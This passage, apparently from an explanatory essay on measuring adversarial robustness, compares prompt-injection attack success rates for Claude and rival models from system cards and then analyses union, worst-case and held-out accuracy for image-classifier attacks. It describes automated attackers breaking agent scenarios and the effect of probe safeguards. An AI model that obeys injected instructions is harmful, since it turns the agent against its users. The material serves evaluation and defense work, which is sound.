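Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives success rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. Among models from other companies, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,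 reviews.)

The next table compares measured rates with the rates the formula would give if every task carried the same risk. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Those for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | 1 attempt | Several attempts | If every task had the same risk |
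|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |

All the measured rates are below the formula's, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens with the number of attempts, as one would expect if some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The kind of task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th.

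Comparing figures from different cards can be misleading if the attack pool has changed. In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. The benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The later test also included fallbacks, in which a filter sends some requests to an older model. Anthropic found that fallbacks did not raise the success rate on this benchmark for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5, so the larger pool is the more likely reason for the increase. The rate appears to fall by half, from 2.0% to 1.0%, if the July figure for Opus 5 is compared with the September figure for Fable 5.1, but it fell by almost four fifths, from 4.8% to 1.0%, when both models took the September version of the test.

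### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

Both cards also report tests with an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts per scenario. For these tests, Anthropic gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model works through a problem before answering, and "probes" are an added safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

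| Card and test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, coding | Opus 4.8, reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| July, computer use | Opus 4.8, reasoning | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| July, computer use | Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| September, coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5, reasoning | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5, reasoning, probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
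| September, coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1, reasoning | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| September, coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

In 17 scenarios of the July coding test, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.8 failed. If each attempt had an independent 7.03% chance of success, the chance of this happening in a given scenario would be less than one in a million. All the successful attempts were in the other 23 scenarios, where the success rate was about 12%.

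The two rates can rank models or settings differently. In the July computer-use test, reasoning raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 but lowered the number of broken scenarios. The drop was only two scenarios out of 14, so it could easily be chance. In the September coding test, Fable 5.1 had a higher share of successful attempts than Sonnet 5 without reasoning, but two fewer broken scenarios.

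In the same test, probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, so the count of broken scenarios doesn't show the improvement. Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from responses by the older fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The 56.87% therefore applies to the combined system, not to Fable 5.1 alone.

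## Which summary fits an adversary who chooses the attack

Which summary fits an adversary depends on how much they can choose and whether they choose before or after seeing the input. An attacker who can make 200 attempts on one scenario can keep whatever works, but someone who buys a single program for altering pictures and runs it on every upload can't.

### Letting the adversary set the weights

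The weighted average describes an attacker who draws attacks blindly, with the weights as frequencies. Suppose the adversary sets those weights instead. If they must pick one set for the whole test, they put all the weight on the most damaging attack:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathrm{acc}_j=\min_{j}\,\mathrm{acc}_j=W$$

If they can pick a new set of weights for each input, they put all the weight on an attack that breaks that input, if there is one:

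$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{w_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,s_{ij}=U$$

Average, worst-single-attack and union accuracy are all weighted averages of a model's results across the attacks, but they differ in who sets the weights. The adversary can't choose them in average accuracy, chooses them once for all inputs in worst-single-attack accuracy, and chooses them separately for each input in union accuracy.

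Worst-single-attack accuracy suits the buyer of the picture-altering program, who chooses an attack only once. A patterned shirt that hides its wearer from surveillance cameras is even more limited, because it shows every camera the same pattern, while the attacks in the table compute a new change for each picture.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive both results for training losses. (They are not the group that developed CAS.) Putting all the weight on one attack makes training unstable, so they add a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With error rates *e*ⱼ in place of losses, the adversary's problem becomes

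$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,e_j-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(w_j-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^2$$

A very large γ keeps the weights equal and gives the plain average, while a γ near zero gives the accuracy under the worst single attack. For defense A, any γ up to 0.6 puts all the weight on attack 3, so accuracy is 20%. At γ = 1, the weights are 6.7%, 16.7% and 76.7%, and accuracy is 34.7%. The penalty could represent an attacker who has some reason to vary their methods, such as avoiding detection.

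Weights of this kind are also useful in training. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a later version of the paper, reports a union accuracy of 64.1% on MNIST, compared with 58.4% for MSD on the same attack pool. Most of the improvement was under ℓ∞ attacks, where MSD was weakest (62.7%, compared with 76.1% for the weighted method).

An attacker who can't choose a separate attack for every input may still be able to sort inputs into groups and pick an attack for each group. Rough sorting can be as effective as choosing for every input. Against defense C, an attacker who can only tell inputs 1 to 5 from inputs 6 to 10 would use attack 3 on the first group and attack 1 on the second. Only inputs 5 and 6 survive, so accuracy is 20%, the same as C's union accuracy.

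### The argument for union accuracy

The case for union accuracy as the security figure depends on four premises:

1. The attacker has every attack in the pool.
2. They can tell which attack works on each input.
3. Each attack costs them about the same.
4. They have no other attacks.

An attacker who lacks some of the attacks, can't tell which will work or can't run them all does less damage than union accuracy implies, while one who has attacks from outside the pool may do more.

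### Attackers with part of the pool

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues describe three ways a new attack can come to light after a company deploys a model. Researchers may publish it, an adversary may discover it, or the company's own security team may find it. If the security team finds it first, the defender's pool includes an attack that adversaries don't have yet.

Limiting which attacks the adversary can use can change which defense ranks first. If an attacker has only attacks 1 and 2, defense A stays correct on inputs 1 to 8, B on inputs 1 to 5 and C on inputs 3 to 6. Their accuracies are 80%, 50% and 40%, so A moves from last place to first.

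But this objection is only as strong as the evidence that attackers don't have attack 3. Researchers often publish the code for their attacks, and attackers can keep using a method once they learn it. An evaluator who leaves an attack out of the pool should explain why and report union accuracy with and without it.

### Attackers who can't tell what will work

An advertiser can see whether an ad got past a blocker, but someone with one chance and no view of the model may have to guess. Suppose an attacker identifies a working attack, when there is one, with probability *r*, and otherwise draws an attack at random. If *r* is the same for every input, accuracy is

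$$r\,U+(1-r)\,\bar A$$

In the running example, A has the highest accuracy when *r* is below about 14%, C when *r* is between about 14% and 25%, and B when *r* is above 25%. So an attacker doesn't have to be right very often for the defense with the best union accuracy to be the best choice.

In real results the threshold can be much higher. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* compares two CIFAR-10 models over four attacks. The first, trained on the largest of the four losses, had a union accuracy of 37.44% and an average of 54.18%. The second, updated for one new attack at a time with a penalty on output changes, had 34.92% and 58.85%. By the formula above, the first model is the better choice only when *r* exceeds about 65%.

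Many attackers can get close to certainty, though. Anyone with a copy of the model can test every attack privately and submit only what works. An attacker without a copy can retry if they can see the outcome. Trying attack 1 and then attack 3 on every input is enough to bring C down to its union accuracy. A system that locks after one failed attempt prevents these retries, so an evaluator who relies on a lower *r* should state how many attempts the system allows.

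Hiding which model is running may not help much either. The min-max paper also tested attacks that look for a single ℓ∞ change that fools four undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers at once. An attack that weighted the four models equally fooled all of them on 70.5% of pictures, and adjusting the weights raised this to 81.2%. However, the attacker had access to all four models, and defended models would be harder to fool.

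### Costly and conspicuous attacks

Some attacks need thousands of queries, and some leave traces that a person would notice. If a success is worth more to the attacker than the most expensive attack costs, they will use whichever attack works. Differences in cost then affect how much the attacker spends but not union accuracy. If attack 3 costs more than a success is worth, the attacker won't use it, and defense A's accuracy is 80% again.

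Visibility can change the result more gradually. Let *h*ⱼ be the chance that a human reviewer notices attack *j* and stops it. An attacker who knows these chances picks the least noticeable attack that works on each input, and the share of inputs on which the system holds is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,(1-s_{ij})(1-h_j)$$

If reviewers catch 75% of uses of attack 3 and no uses of the other attacks, A holds on 60% of inputs, B on 50% and C on 35%. Eight of A's ten inputs are vulnerable only to attack 3, so A stays ahead of B as long as reviewers catch more than 62.5% of uses of that attack.

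An evaluator would need to measure these detection rates, since a more damaging attack isn't always easier to see. When Kang and colleagues optimized simulated snow to fool a classifier, the snowflakes became fainter but did more harm than heavy random snowfall. The human study in the 2023 revision of their benchmark tested whether people could still recognize what a picture showed. That doesn't provide detection rates, because a reviewer might recognize a cat in a picture and still notice that someone has tampered with it.

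### Attacks outside the pool

The premise that the attacker has no other attacks is the hardest to defend. A pool of attacks may miss perturbations that its own threat models allow. Min-max training's 64.1% on MNIST fell to 58.3% in a second test with an extended version of AutoAttack on the same three norms. MSD fell from 58.4% to 54.8%, so min-max training's lead shrank from 5.7 points to 3.5.

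Developers may also fit their defenses to a well-known pool of attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this risk for AutoAttack in *RobustBench* and invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense. Zhang and Wang aimed such an attack at their own router, and it reduced accuracy below their headline union figure.

#### Mixing two kinds of change

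An attacker can also combine two attacks from the pool on the same picture, which union accuracy does not cover. Tramèr and Boneh call one way of doing this an *affine attack*. The attacker splits one budget between two threat models, using a share β of the allowed change in *S*₁ and the remaining share in *S*₂:

$$r_1\in\beta S_1,\qquad r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\qquad 0\le\beta\le 1$$

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, an even split allows rotations of up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shifts of up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and ℓ∞ noise of 2/255 instead of 4/255.

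For two ℓp threat models and a linear classifier, mixing gains nothing. Such a classifier computes a score *u*·*x* + *b* and answers according to its sign, so a change *r* moves the score by *u*·*r*. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are full-sized changes, the mixture moves the score by

$$u\cdot\big(\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2\big)=\beta\,(u\cdot r_1)+(1-\beta)(u\cdot r_2)\le\max(u\cdot r_1,\;u\cdot r_2)$$

A weighted mean of two effects can't exceed the larger one, so the attacker does at least as well with a single kind of change as with a mix of both. The same holds for a network that behaves linearly within both budgets around each image.

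Rotations are different, because a small rotation can sometimes do as much damage as a large one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing rotations with ℓ∞ noise is then strictly stronger than either attack alone, even against linear classifiers. Their proof builds an input whose score is 1.1 units on the correct side. The worst rotation and the worst noise each remove 1 unit, so the classifier still gets the input right under either attack alone. But the worst rotation uses only 2 of the 49 positions in the rotation budget, which leaves 96% of the noise budget. Together they remove 1.96 units, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

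For nonlinear classifiers, even ℓp mixtures can be stronger. In a version of the earlier two-class task, the weak features have means of ±η, and the attacker's budgets are 1.5η for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1. One nonlinear classifier has an accuracy of at least 65% against the union of the two threat models. It uses the sign of the strong feature but ignores its magnitude, so an ℓ1 attacker who has flipped that sign gains nothing by pushing the feature further. The attacker has to use the rest of the budget on the weak features, where it has little effect.

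On this task, a mixed attack limits every classifier to at most 50% accuracy. It uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to move the mean of each weak feature to 0, and one third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature to 0. Inputs with opposite labels then become indistinguishable.

Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed attacks on models they had trained on the larger of two losses. Each mixed attack combines two kinds of change under reduced limits. To combine rotations with ℓ∞ changes, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran the reduced ℓ∞ attack on each result and kept the worst. To combine ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes, they updated the two in turn.

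| Data and attacks | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |

On MNIST, at least 212 of the 1,000 test pictures survived every separate attack but not a mixture of them. Even union accuracy can therefore greatly overstate robustness to an attacker who combines only familiar kinds of change within one full budget.

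Tramèr and Boneh think the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 result suggests that such mixtures are no stronger than the union, as the linear theory predicts. That seems slightly too strong, because the mixture succeeded on at least 31 images where the separate attacks had failed. A longer search with one kind of change might also have succeeded on some of them.

An adversary who mixes attacks would probably defeat the routing program described earlier, which sends pictures with black edges to a rotation specialist. Shifting a picture by one pixel creates a black edge and leaves two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget for attacking that specialist, which had 0.0% accuracy under the full ℓ∞ attack.

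An attacker may also apply several changes to one picture, each at full strength. In the 2024 paper, Dai and colleagues define a loss for this case that applies all the attacks in the worst order. They consider both this loss and the union realistic for security-critical uses. An evaluator who uses this loss has to check that the changed picture still matches its label, because several allowed changes may add up to one that isn't allowed. The CARBEN benchmark tests combinations of ℓ∞ noise with rotations and colour shifts of the whole picture. In the MultiRobustBench paper, Dai and colleagues point out that such whole-picture changes are weaker than attacks that adjust individual pixels.

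### Averages over held-out attacks

Mixtures combine known attacks, but an adversary may also use an attack that nobody has invented yet. Union accuracy over known attacks doesn't directly measure robustness to a new one, and Kang and colleagues argue for testing on attacks that the defender did not train against. They compare the problem to training a model on one kind of data and using it on another, where researchers also test on several unfamiliar data sets. They grant that testing on six held-out attacks can't guarantee robustness to every conceivable attack.

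The argument for averaging is that if new kinds of attack were independent draws from some population, mean accuracy over a sample of held-out attacks would be an unbiased estimate of accuracy against the next one. Union accuracy would be biased, because adding attacks to the sample can lower it but never raise it.

Some evidence suggests that robustness carries over predictably to new conditions. *OODRobustBench* (2023) tested 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and six unfamiliar threat models. Robustness fell severely under these shifts, but it had a strong, positive linear correlation with robustness under the original conditions. If that relation held for every defense, we would have little need to test on held-out attacks.

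But individual defenses can depart from it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* tests two models trained only against ℓ2 changes, one of them with a penalty on how much random noise alters its outputs. The table shows accuracies in percent. The middle columns are calculated from the paper's results for the 11 attacks that neither model trained on.

| Training | ℓ2 (trained on) | Mean of 11 unseen attacks | Lowest of three unseen attacks, on average | Union of all 12 |
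|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 70.0 | 41.9 | 19.4 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 with noise penalty | 66.7 | 47.6 | 29.4 | 6.2 |

The model with the penalty is worse on the attack both models trained on but better on the unseen ones, so the held-out average provides information that accuracy on the known attack doesn't. It is still only a rough forecast of accuracy on a new attack. The unpenalized model's accuracies on the 11 attacks range from 0.8% to 80.3%. If we treat the attacks as an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 25% to 59%, and accuracy on any single new attack could be well outside it.

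The main objection is that adversaries do not draw new attacks at random. They try different attacks and keep the ones that work. Kang and colleagues similarly write that adversaries adapt their attacks. Selection made a large difference in their experiments, where random versions of their fog, snow and other distortions barely affected classifiers but optimized versions caused confident mistakes.

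The fourth column of the table gives a rough idea of the effect by showing the expected accuracy when an attacker tries three of the 11 unseen attacks, chosen at random, then uses the most damaging one on every input. Accuracy falls from 41.9% to 19.4% for the model trained on ℓ2 alone, and an attacker who chose among the three separately for each input could lower it further.

The held-out average therefore suits a model's first encounter with an attack designed against a different model. Once attackers have had time to choose among new methods, a low result on any held-out attack is a better warning than the average. A report that gives the average should also list the result for each held-out attack and confirm that the developer did not train on any of them.

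### One success among many inputs

All the summaries so far average over inputs, which suits someone who cares about the share of inputs that get through. An attacker who has many pictures that would serve equally well needs only one of them to succeed. If the attacker can choose the attack for each of *m* independently drawn inputs, the chance that the model withstands them all is

$$U^m$$

A model with a union accuracy of 99% has a 36.6% chance of withstanding attacks on all of 100 inputs. Raising that chance to 95% would require a union accuracy of about 99.95%. For three inputs, the chance is 12.5% for defense B, 0.8% for C and zero for A. These figures rank the defenses in the same order as union accuracy but are a better guide to the danger. As with repeated attempts on a language model, the chance falls more slowly with the number of inputs when inputs tend to fail together.

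### Valuing recovery

Since no model seems likely to withstand every future attack, Dai and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that defenses should also recover quickly. They call this *adversarial resilience* and define it with four limits:

- the error allowed on unaltered inputs
- the error allowed on attacks already seen
- a higher error allowed when a new attack first appears
- the time allowed for an update that brings the error on the new attack down to the limit for attacks already seen

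The definition works with average or worst-case error, so it adds to the choice of summary without replacing it.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries*, a CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ2 changes had 2.1% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that slightly warps pictures. After 2.8 hours of further training on StAdv alone, this rose to 54.5%, but accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. A model trained with a penalty on output changes during both stages started at 48.2% under StAdv and reached 61.5% after 4.2 hours of further training. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell less, from 69.8% to 62.2%.

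Updating a model can be much faster than training from scratch. Updating with the penalty took 3.4 hours when the last of four attacks was added, whereas training a new model on the largest of the four losses took 61.1 hours. The new model's union accuracy was 2.5 points higher, so the faster update meant lower worst-case accuracy. On two other data sets, training from scratch also gave better results.

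These times cover only computation. The defender also has to notice the attack and work out how it operates. Dai and colleagues warn that a defender who learns directly from submitted inputs lacks correct labels for them. They also warn that an attacker could submit inputs designed to spoil the training.

A report should give the accuracy on first contact, the accuracy after the update and the time between them as separate figures. Averaging the two accuracies over time would repeat the mistake of assuming that attacks are drawn at random, because an attacker with a new method can carry out most of their attacks before the update arrives.

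### What to report

Evaluators often don't know which kind of adversary a system will face. Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness evaluation and found no field studies of attacks on systems in use. Evaluators can still use one table of marks to answer several questions, as the running example shows.

| Adversary | What to report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws attacks at random | Average accuracy, with the weights and their source | **63.3%** | 50% | 60% |
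| Uses one attack for all inputs | Lowest per-attack accuracy, with the attack's name | 20% | 50% | **60%** |
| Picks from all three attacks for each input | Union accuracy, with the full pool | 0% | **50%** | 20% |
| Picks for each input but lacks attack 3 | Union accuracy over attacks 1 and 2, with the reason for the exclusion | **80%** | 50% | 40% |
| Identifies a working attack half the time, otherwise draws at random | Average and union accuracy, with the number of attempts allowed | 31.7% | **50%** | 40% |
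| Picks for each input, but reviewers catch 75% of uses of attack 3 | Share of inputs on which the system holds, with measured detection rates | **60%** | 50% | 35% |
| Needs one success in three inputs | Chance of withstanding all three | 0% | **12.5%** | 0.8% |

Per-attack accuracies are enough to calculate the figures only for an attacker who picks an attack at random or uses one attack throughout. Zhang and Wang's format adds union accuracy, which covers every other adversary in the table except the one who lacks attack 3 and the one who faces reviewers. Those two require the results for each input or further union accuracies.

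The marks cover only the attacks in the tested pool. If an attacker could combine threat models, a report should add at least one attack that mixes them. It should also include an adaptive attack on the defense and, if attackers may use larger budgets than the test did, accuracy-budget curves. Scionis and colleagues found that these curves can cross above the customary budget.

An operator who can show that attackers lack attack 3, or that reviewers catch most uses of it, has good reason to deploy A. C is the best choice against an attacker who must use the same attack throughout. Without evidence that attackers are limited in either way, the operator should choose B, and A's developers should work on attack 3 first.
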